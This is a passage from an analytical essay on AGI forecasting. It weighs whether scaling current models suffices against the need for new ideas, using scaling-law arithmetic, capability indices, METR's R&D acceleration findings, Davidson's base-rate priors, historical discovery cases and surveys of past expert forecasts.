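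Researchers could separate cognitive limits from hardware limits by having a person and an AI control the same robot, through the same cameras and sensors, to tidy a series of unfamiliar homes. If the person did much better, the AI would lack something that belongs in any broad definition of cognitive work. If they did equally well, the remaining difficulties would lie in the robot's motors, sensors and skin. Solving those would still matter a great deal for physical jobs such as plumbing, but a definition of human-level AI limited to cognitive work would not require it.

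## Deciding whether scale is enough or a new idea is needed

LeCun's claim that machines lack a world model is part of a wider dispute over whether developers can reach human-level AI by scaling up the kind of system they already have. Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They distinguish whether scaling will keep producing gains from whether those gains are the ones human-level AI needs. For example, a company's models could get better at predicting text every year for a decade and still be unable to learn a trade from a few examples.

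### What ten times more computing buys

For pretraining, the question about continued gains has a fairly precise answer, at least over the range that developers have tried. Researchers call the average penalty a model incurs per token, on text it has not seen, its loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and found that this formula fitted their losses well:

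L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text. From their results, the researchers estimated that E is 1.69, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28.

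The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives an extra loss of 0.08 for the weights and 0.16 for the text, for a total loss of about 1.94. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the computing needed is proportional to N times D. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase N and D by about the same factor, so ten times more computing allows about 3.2 times as many weights and tokens.

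| Computing | Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss | Equivalent probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10 times more | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 100 times more | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16.3% |

The first tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by 0.07 and the next by 0.05. Removing half of the avoidable loss takes a hundredfold increase. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

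The constants are less precise than they look. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same data in 2024 and got about 1.82 for E, which leaves less room for improvement. OpenAI doesn't know the corresponding floor for its own data either.

The formula also shows why developers worry about running out of text. If D stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinite number of weights would lower Chinchilla's loss by only 0.08, slightly more than a tenfold increase in computing would if the text grew too. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032. Developers have responded by generating text with models and by relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own practice material. Nobody knows yet how far these methods can replace human writing.

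### Lower loss and new abilities

Improvements about as small as going from 14.4% to 15.5% have come with large changes in what models can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They measure how well models predict OpenAI's internal code, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics.

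Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear between losses of 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

One reason is that loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular ability. Suppose a certain kind of reasoning matters for one token in 10,000, and a larger model raises the probability it gives to the right token in those places from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045, too little to notice on a graph, even though the model has gained an important ability.

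The way people score tests may also make progress look more sudden than it is. Because errors compound, a rise from 80% to 95% accuracy per step lifts the success rate on ten-step questions from 11% to 60%. Sarma and colleagues describe research finding that many apparently sudden jumps in ability turn into smooth improvement when researchers score probabilities instead of whole answers. But knowing this doesn't help anyone predict which ability will become useful next, or whether lower loss will bring the abilities that human-level AI needs.

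### The case that scale is enough

Supporters of scaling first point out that the relationship between loss and computing has held as computing increased by many orders of magnitude, and they see no principled reason for it to fail at any particular size. This is a reasonable argument about loss over the next few tenfold increases in computing. It is weaker over longer ranges because, as Genewein and colleagues note, simple scaling laws sometimes break down.

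The historical argument comes from Richard Sutton's short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision tried to build human knowledge into their programs, and each time, general methods that could use more computing overtook those programs. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of medical programs from the 1970s, for which researchers turned doctors' expertise into hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out anything the doctors could not put into words.

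Sutton's history is a good reason to distrust proposals to add hand-written knowledge to LLMs. But it is about which kinds of method work best once computing is plentiful, and somebody had to invent those methods first. Sutton himself wants fundamentally new ideas about how networks learn, so he disagrees with those who think current methods are enough.

The best evidence that scale is enough is that LLM-based systems can now do many things critics expected LLMs to fail at, including answering common-sense questions about photographs, playing unfamiliar games and doing original mathematics. As far as outsiders can tell, these systems still use transformers, the network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer predicts each token by weighing all the earlier tokens against one another. It replaced an older design called the LSTM, which processed text one token at a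 time and had to compress the earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size.

This record should make people cautious about claiming that an ability requires a new architecture. But it does not show that every remaining problem will be solved the same way, because it includes only problems that have been solved. Models still need far more data than people do, and robots still struggle in unfamiliar kitchens.

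### The case that something is missing

LeCun has long held that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", he said before he left Meta in November 2025. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports his reasoning that LLMs have succeeded "because language is easy" and that no system can act sensibly unless it can predict the consequences of its actions.

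The principle is plausible, but LLM-based agents evidently predict some consequences well enough to finish long programming jobs and plan their moves in unfamiliar games. His argument is stronger for physical work, where LLMs have shown much less ability.

LeCun also complained at Davos that everyone in Silicon Valley was "digging the same trench". He could be right about this even if his own approach fails. If nearly all the money goes into one method, its steady progress shows little about the alternatives, because hardly anyone has tried them on the same scale. LeCun has an interest in saying so, because he founded a company, AMI Labs, to build world models.

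Ilya Sutskever's view is harder for supporters of scaling to dismiss. He was one of the three researchers behind the 2012 ImageNet network and co-founded OpenAI, and few people have done more to show what scale can achieve. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Now, he says, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Part of his argument is that scaling has diminishing returns, and the formula supports this. Anyone with a grant could try a training run ten times larger when a run cost $10,000. At $1 billion, only a few companies could do so, and the loss would fall by less. Sutskever also runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that is betting on new research.

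In early 2026 Sam Altman told an audience he would bet that researchers could still find a new architecture offering as large a gain as transformers had over LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as a retreat from Altman's statement fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Marcus reads too much into it. In the words he quotes, Altman predicts that a better architecture exists and suggests using AI to help find it, but does not say that AGI requires one. Altman could expect a better architecture and still believe that OpenAI knows how to build AGI without it.

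Industry leaders still disagree about whether current methods are enough. Demis Hassabis expects to need one or two more breakthroughs, while Greg Brockman expects text models to reach human-level AI by a path he can already see. Sarma and colleagues place Dario Amodei with those who expect current methods to be enough, partly because he expects models to help build their successors. They all see the same public results, and most have seen unpublished results too, so better information alone would probably not make them agree.

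Thomas (2025) raises a more theoretical objection in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, arguing that AGI is limited by theory rather than by data or scale. Part of the argument is about cause and effect. Suppose medical records show that people who take a certain vitamin are healthier. The vitamin may help, or healthy people may be more likely to take vitamins. Both explanations can produce identical records, but they imply different results if doctors gave the vitamin to everyone. A system that only observes can't tell them apart without further assumptions, no matter how many records it has.

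The logic is correct, but LLMs are trained on reports of experiments as well as records of observations, and agents that run programs and receive the results are carrying out experiments.

Thomas also argues that training only selects one model from the fixed family that the network's design allows, so it can never produce an idea outside that family. But the family is enormous, and an LLM that can write notes and run programs can work with ideas its weights don't represent directly. Brains also have an inherited layout that learning doesn't redesign, yet people come up with new theories. Thomas may have found a limit on what models can learn from observation, but the argument doesn't show that this limit is below human level.

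### What researchers thought in March 2025

In a survey of AI researchers, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the survey in March 2025 with a report on the future of the field by a panel of 24 researchers.

The Decoder reports that 67% of the respondents worked in universities and 53% in North America, and van der Weij gives the corporate share as 19%, so the respondents were not a representative sample of the people building the leading models. University researchers know a great deal about how existing methods fail. They also have little chance of training a giant model themselves, so they benefit more if progress depends on new ideas than if it depends on data centres, while the opposite is true for people at the companies.

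The question's wording is a bigger problem than the sample. The question was only about scaling up "current AI approaches", which is a broader category than LLMs. Someone who expected current methods to need one modest addition could have given the same answer as someone who thought deep learning was a dead end. It is also unclear whether "current" included the reasoning models that OpenAI began releasing in September 2024.

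This matters because much of the progress since then has come from those models. By late 2026 they had solved famous mathematical problems and learned unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people, which many of the respondents probably did not expect. But if large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning counts as a new approach, the 76% were arguably right, because companies had to add something to pretraining. The survey recorded widespread doubt about scaling alone, and no leading company has relied on it.

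### A stream of moderate ideas

A middle position is that progress comes from many useful ideas of moderate size, rather than from scale alone or a single great discovery. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks whether the path to AGI will have "aha" moments or be a long grind, after which nobody will be able to say what the key insights were.

To test this position, researchers need to measure ability separately from loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index does so by combining many benchmarks into one scale. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams on which different people answer different questions. In the version that Epoch AI uses, a model with capability C has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D of

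1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test are still comparable if other models took both tests, so an easy benchmark from 2021 and a hard one from 2026 can share a scale. The index can only be as broad as its benchmarks, though, and most of those have answers that a computer can check.

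Anthropic has its own version, which adds internal benchmarks. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, used it to show how poorly loss tracks ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from a Chinese technology news site, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
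| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

This is close to an experiment on the value of a new idea. With GPT-4.5, OpenAI mostly scaled up pretraining, and the score was 10 points higher than GPT-4o's. With o1 and o3, OpenAI left pretraining almost unchanged and used reinforcement learning to teach the models to reason at length, which added about 15 and 22 points. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern with smaller gains. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

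thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so nearly all the progress in between must have come from later stages of training. The exact trend in loss is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and tested on little data. Pretraining began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computing.

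Researchers also measure the computing saved by better methods. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to match the 2012 ImageNet network has fallen about threefold a year. They also cite Anson Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which estimates that, for modern models, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. By comparison, better hardware increases the computing a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year, and spending on it has grown about 2.5 times a year.

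The sixfold figure is uncertain, partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one. The small model then looks very efficient, because its computing total leaves out what was used to train the large one.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has contributed more than computing power to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than five times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. That would be a surprisingly small increase if scale were the main cause of the progress since then.

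But progress in ideas also depends on computing. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work. A laboratory with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments, and some of the gains from its extra computing will later be counted in the statistics as better algorithms.

### Whether such ideas count as scientific advances

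If a scientific advance has to make possible something that more money, data or computing would not, most efficiency gains do not count. A method that trains the same model for a sixth of the cost is equivalent to having six times as much computing. But this distinction becomes hard to maintain over several years, because the gains compound. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, five years of improvements reduce the computing needed by a factor of nearly 8,000. A company that can train a model today for $100 million would have needed almost $800 billion of computing to get the same result with the methods of five years earlier. In principle, money could have replaced the new methods, but nobody has that much to spend on one model.

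It also matters whether the savings come from many small ideas or a few large ones. Genewein and colleagues say they come largely from many incremental changes. In 2025, an MIT team led by Hans Gundlach reached a different conclusion about the years 2012 to 2023. The individual improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed by far the most, because the advantage of transformers grows with the amount of computing used.

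The scaling formula helps distinguish ordinary improvements from scientific advances. An ordinary improvement lowers A or B, which saves about the same proportion of computing at every model size. A better exponent, α or β, saves a larger proportion as models grow, so an idea that looks minor in a small test can become decisive in larger models. By this standard, the transformer was clearly a scientific advance, while a better way to filter training text usually is not.

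Reinforcement learning for reasoning does not fit neatly into either group. Researchers had trained networks by reward since the early 1990s, and by 2022 they knew that LLMs solve more problems when they write out their working. Combining the two also depended on scale, since earlier models could not reason well enough in writing for rewards to improve their reasoning much. But GPT-4.5 shows that scaling up pretraining improved models less than the new combination did, at least at sizes anyone could afford. It therefore seems right to call the combination a scientific advance, though it needed no new architecture.

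If that is correct, both camps were partly wrong about 2023 to 2026, because progress required more than scaling up pretraining but did not require replacing the LLM. The middle position describes those years best, but it may not hold for the abilities that are still missing. Researchers may keep finding ways to improve transformers without finding one that lets a model learn from as little data as a child does.

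### Whether AI can find the missing ideas itself

Current methods could lead to human-level AI indirectly, by producing systems that discover what is missing. METR looked for signs of this inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. It concluded in November that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a ratio of 1.9 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

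Anthropic's staff gave a much more dramatic figure. In informal polls they estimated that the latest internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, but it is easier to reconcile with the measured result than it may seem. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

times as fast. Waiting for experiments to finish could easily be part of that other half.

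There are good reasons to be cautious about the doubling. The index favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no change in the rate afterwards. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on unreleased models. Outsiders cannot examine the rest of the evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

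Even a true doubling would not show that AI can make the discoveries that matter. Anthropic's researchers mostly use their models as assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, summarised METR's conclusion: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Assistants that write code faster will help researchers try more ideas of the kinds they already have, which would bring moderate ideas sooner but not necessarily produce another idea as important as the transformer.

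Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger form of the sceptical position. It holds that current systems can't reach AGI or invent the architectures that would, because the necessary breakthroughs require creative leaps that only people can reliably make. Mathematical results from 2026 have weakened this view considerably. OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which most specialists had believed was true, and finding a better way to train networks does not obviously require more originality than disproving that conjecture did.

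Pachocki expects a similar change in AI research. He points out that researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and he thinks AI could produce an avalanche of fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. He says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models.

This could be slower in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a proof in hours, but an idea about training may show its value only in a large and expensive run. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs, for example, grows with scale. Ideas about learning on the job are even harder to test, since researchers may have to wait months to see what the model has learned. AI will therefore probably find improvements to pretraining sooner than a solution to continual learning.

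The people closest to the work do not expect the present limits to last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this. Amodei wrote in an essay of 30 November, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that AI could not yet build its successor but might be able to before long. The newsletter regards such warnings as good publicity for a company that had just listed its shares. That is a fair reason to discount Amodei's statement, but not METR's assessment.

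### What evidence would favour each side

Sarma and colleagues suggest testing whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more do well on truly unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. Success would favour the view that scale is enough. If the models remained brittle after such a large increase in scale, the case for a missing idea would be much stronger. Further declines in loss will not settle the dispute, because both sides expect them.

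Such a run would be hard to interpret because the company would surely change its methods too. A cleaner test is to keep an old method fixed and increase only the computing. A laboratory could use its 2023 methods to train a series of models, from small to fairly large, and measure how many examples each model needs to learn an unfamiliar skill. If that number fell steadily towards the human level, more computing would probably close the gap. If it levelled off well above the human level, closing the gap would take a new idea. The laboratory could then repeat the series with its current methods to find out whether it had already found one.

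Those who favour a different architecture could make their case by beating LLMs at an important task with far fewer resources. For instance, LeCun's company might build a robot that learned household chores from a hundredth of the experience rival robots needed. Most LLM companies would then adopt the method, and their doing so would be better evidence for this view than any survey.

Evidence that AI can be an inventor would be a new idea rather than a rate of progress. An AI system would have to propose a change to how models learn that its developers had not suggested, and other laboratories would have to confirm that the benefit grows with scale or that the change provides an ability that larger models lacked. Companies have strong commercial reasons to keep such an idea secret, so outsiders may learn of it only when an organization like METR is allowed to see the company's records or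 when a competitor finds it too.

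## Estimating how long an unmade discovery will take

If human-level AI still needs a new idea, the date it arrives depends on when somebody has that idea. Forecasters have much better tools for extrapolating trends than for predicting discoveries.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a trend to estimate when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI let these engineers program twice as fast as they could without it, a gain of 1 over their unaided speed. He guessed that the gain doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to programming 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives an estimate of spring 2028. If AI was making the engineers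 only 1.2 times as fast, the gain would have to grow from 0.2 to 19, which would take 33 months, so even a large error in the estimate of the current gain moves the date by only a year.

A discovery usually has no such quantity to track. Suppose researchers have the same chance of finding an idea every year, about 3.4%, which makes them equally likely to find it before or after 20 years. They then have a 10% chance of finding it within three years and a 10% chance of needing more than 66. If they search for ten years and fail, the expected remaining wait is as long as it was at the start. In practice nobody knows the yearly chance, which widens the range further.

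### A base rate from seventy years without success

One way to estimate the yearly chance is to ignore how AI works and look only at how long people have been trying to build it. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI became a research field. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability they should give to AGI arriving by a certain date.

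He started from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a person who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day. The rule amounts to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the proportion of sunrises. If each year of AI research is one attempt, then after n failed years the rule gives a 1 in (n + 2) chance of success in the next year.

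The trouble is that Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the very first year, and 91% within the first ten. Ambitious research almost never goes that well. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance, p. Choosing 1/300 is like starting with an imaginary record of one success in 300 attempts. After n real failures, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (n + 1/p)

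The chance of failing next year is therefore (n + 1/p − 1) / (n + 1/p). For the year after, both the top and the bottom of the fraction are larger by one. When the forecaster multiplies the fractions for m years, each bottom cancels the next top, and only the first top and the last bottom remain. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of success within m years:

m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

By the end of 2026 researchers had been trying for 70 years. The formula then gives these results, assuming that none of the systems so far counts as AGI:

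| First-year chance, p | Chance of AGI within 10 more years | Further wait until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 369 years |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 169 years |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 71 years |

Seventy failures make little difference to someone who expected a long search. At p = 1/300, they lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is weak evidence that AGI is far off. A forecaster who uses this method and gets a very low probability must have started out believing that AGI would take centuries.

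The answer therefore depends mostly on p, which Davidson had no good way to measure, so he compared AGI with other goals. He listed 11 ambitious goals of scientific fields that took a median of 75 years to achieve, but such a list leaves out the failures. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. Technologies that transform all of society are so rare that he put the chance below 1 in 130. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and called all the arguments for it fairly weak.

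A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, called it useless because no clear event corresponds to a "first trial". The complaint is fair if the formula is taken to describe repeated attempts, since research accumulates and the work of 1957 was nothing like a complete attempt at AGI. Davidson argues that the formula also makes sense as a statement of uncertainty about how much total effort AGI will require. This answers the objection to the formula, but the forecaster still has to guess p.

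### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and machines than a year in the 1960s. Davidson allowed for this by counting each 1% increase in the total research done as one attempt. He estimated that AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research overall, so each year counted as more attempts. This raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

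He also tried counting each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run. By his figures, the largest run of 2020 used almost 10^18 times as much computing as one dollar bought in 1956. That is nearly 18 tenfold increases in 64 years, or fewer than three a decade. If computing continued to grow fourfold a year, there would be six tenfold increases in the next decade. His central estimate rose to 15%, but mostly because he gave half the weight to starting the count much later than 1956.

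Davidson combined all these versions, gave an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible, and estimated the probability of AGI at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18% by 2036.

These figures leave out most of the evidence people argue about. Someone in isolation since 1956 would not know that AI can prove theorems or that it forgets what it learns on the job. Davidson meant his estimate as a starting point to which forecasters would add such evidence. Suppose systems as capable as those of 2026 are ten times as likely to exist if AGI is less than a decade away as if it is further off. A starting estimate of 5.6% should then rise to about 37%, and one of 2.6% to about 21%. If the factor is 30, they should rise to about 64% and 45%. Nobody has measured this factor, and people who expect AGI soon and people who don't probably disagree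 mostly about its size.

### Counting the missing ideas

Another approach is to estimate how many ideas are missing and how often ideas of that size appear. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis said he thought one or two breakthroughs were missing, on the scale of the transformer or AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, according to RTVI's *В Google предсказали появление сверхразумного ИИ в ближайшие 10 лет*, a Russian news report.

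As an illustration, suppose such breakthroughs come at random, on average once every five years. The chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/5), and the chance of at least two is 1 − e^(−t/5)(1 + t/5). Similar formulas give the chances for larger numbers:

| Breakthroughs needed | Chance of having them within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 86% |
| 2 | 12% | 59% |
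| 3 | 2% | 32% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 5% |

The number of breakthroughs needed greatly affects forecasts, especially short ones, and it is also what researchers know least about. ARC Prize expected its unfamiliar games to require new ideas, but companies mastered them within months without announcing any. Conversely, problems that researchers thought were nearly solved, like machine translation in 1954, turned out to need ideas that nobody had. The five-year average is also optimistic, because it assumes that every breakthrough is one of those needed. If only one in three is, the average wait for each useful one is 15 years, and the chance of getting two within a decade falls from 59% to 14%.

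Davidson tried a version of this model that treats the number of remaining steps as unknown. In the early years it gave much lower chances than his simple formula, but after a few decades the two agreed to within a factor of two, because by then only one step might remain. Counting steps therefore improves a forecast only if the forecaster knows something about what is missing.

### Discoveries that came early and late

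On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in The Times the next day. While walking soon afterwards, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If splitting an atom with one neutron released two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and so on.

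Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He searched for five years, and in December 1938 he suggested withdrawing the secret patent he had given to the British Admiralty. That same month, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. In 1939 Enrico Fermi, who had done much of the leading work on neutrons, put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%. He had one running in Chicago in December 1942. Rutherford was therefore wrong by nine years, rather than by a day as people often tell the story, but nine years is still very little for something he had dismissed altogether.

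Wilbur Wright made a similar mistake about his own work. In 1901, after a summer of glider tests, he told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. Their gliders had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 model wings and found that the published figures they had relied on were wrong. They flew a powered aeroplane two years later.

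Fusion power has taken longer than predicted. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Physicists knew the reaction worked, because it powers the sun and hydrogen bombs, but not that the hot gas would leak out of their magnetic fields much faster than simple theory suggested. In December 2022, a laser experiment in California finally got more energy out of a fuel pellet (3.15 megajoules) than the lasers had put into it (2.05 megajoules), but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion plant supplies electricity yet.

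A lack of money is part of the reason. In 1976 American planners estimated when different budgets would produce a working reactor, and they expected that the lowest budget never would. Congress soon provided even less. This supports Davidson's decision to count effort as well as years.

The speed of experiments probably matters more. The Wright brothers could test a wing in minutes, while fusion researchers may need a decade to build a machine to test an idea. AI researchers can test many ideas about training in days on small networks, but ideas about learning on the job take much longer to test, as ideas in fusion do.

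### Whether anyone would see it coming

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the Wright and Fermi cases in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". The essay opens with a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to react, and that nothing will do this for AGI before it exists. He also argued that experts judge how far away an advance is by how hard it feels with their current tools, so they may say "decades" whether it is fifty years away or two.

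The historical part of this argument has a selection problem. Writers remember Wilbur Wright because he was so badly wrong, and rarely mention engineers who said something would take fifty years and were right. To judge how much weight to give an expert's "decades away", we also need to know how often experts say it when it is true. Suppose that of 100 technologies, 5 will arrive within five years, and that experts call 3 of those 5 far off, along with 90 of the other 95. These experts miss most of the early arrivals, but only 3 of the 93 technologies they call far off, or about 3%, arrive within five years, compared with 5% of all 100. Their opinion is therefore weak evidence that a technology is far off.

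Yudkowsky was right that there would be no agreed signal. In September 2026 prominent people in the industry disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. He was less right that people would find it awkward to take the prospect seriously, since heads of AI companies now regularly discuss it in public. The AI Futures Project, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reasons that if nobody at the AI companies expected to automate programming by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it would happen. Some people there do expect it, so their opinion must count slightly in favour.

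### What happened to earlier forecasts

The early forecasts of human-level AI came from the field's founders and were much too optimistic. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

In 1957, Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. When a computer first did the second depends on what counts as important, but the clearest cases came in 2026, almost 60 years late. Simon and Newell underestimated how much science these achievements would take.

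In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made over more than sixty years. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, and the predictions current in 2012 resembled those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Twenty years is a convenient answer because it is near enough to interest people and far enough away that few of them will check.

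This record is a good reason to distrust a date given on its own, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Forecasters have also badly underestimated AI progress in recent years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. On average, the experts gave it an 8.6% chance of doing so by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Their median dates were 2030 and 2035 respectively. In July 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score, and OpenAI matched it.

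*The case for AGI by 2030*, an online discussion, gives reasons to discount the superforecasters' 2022 views on AGI. They answered before ChatGPT came out, badly misjudged how fast computing would grow, and had earned their reputation on short-term political questions. The first two reasons also apply to many experts. Brooks's forecast for driverless taxis was about eight years too late, which shows that deep knowledge of a field doesn't prevent this kind of mistake.

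Forecasts by prominent people have done badly for the opposite reason. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five well-known predictions whose dates had passed. Only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The four failures included Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are too few to estimate a success rate, and these were chosen because they were prominent. But the results fit the rest of the record, in which forecasters have recently tended to expect AI to pass tests later than it did and to take over jobs sooner than it has. Olympiad problems have definite answers, while a radiologist's job includes much that no exam covers.

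### What researchers answered in surveys

The largest survey of AI researchers asked about every task and every job rather than particular tests. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 2047. The median date for machines being able to take over every occupation, also at a 50% chance, was 2116.

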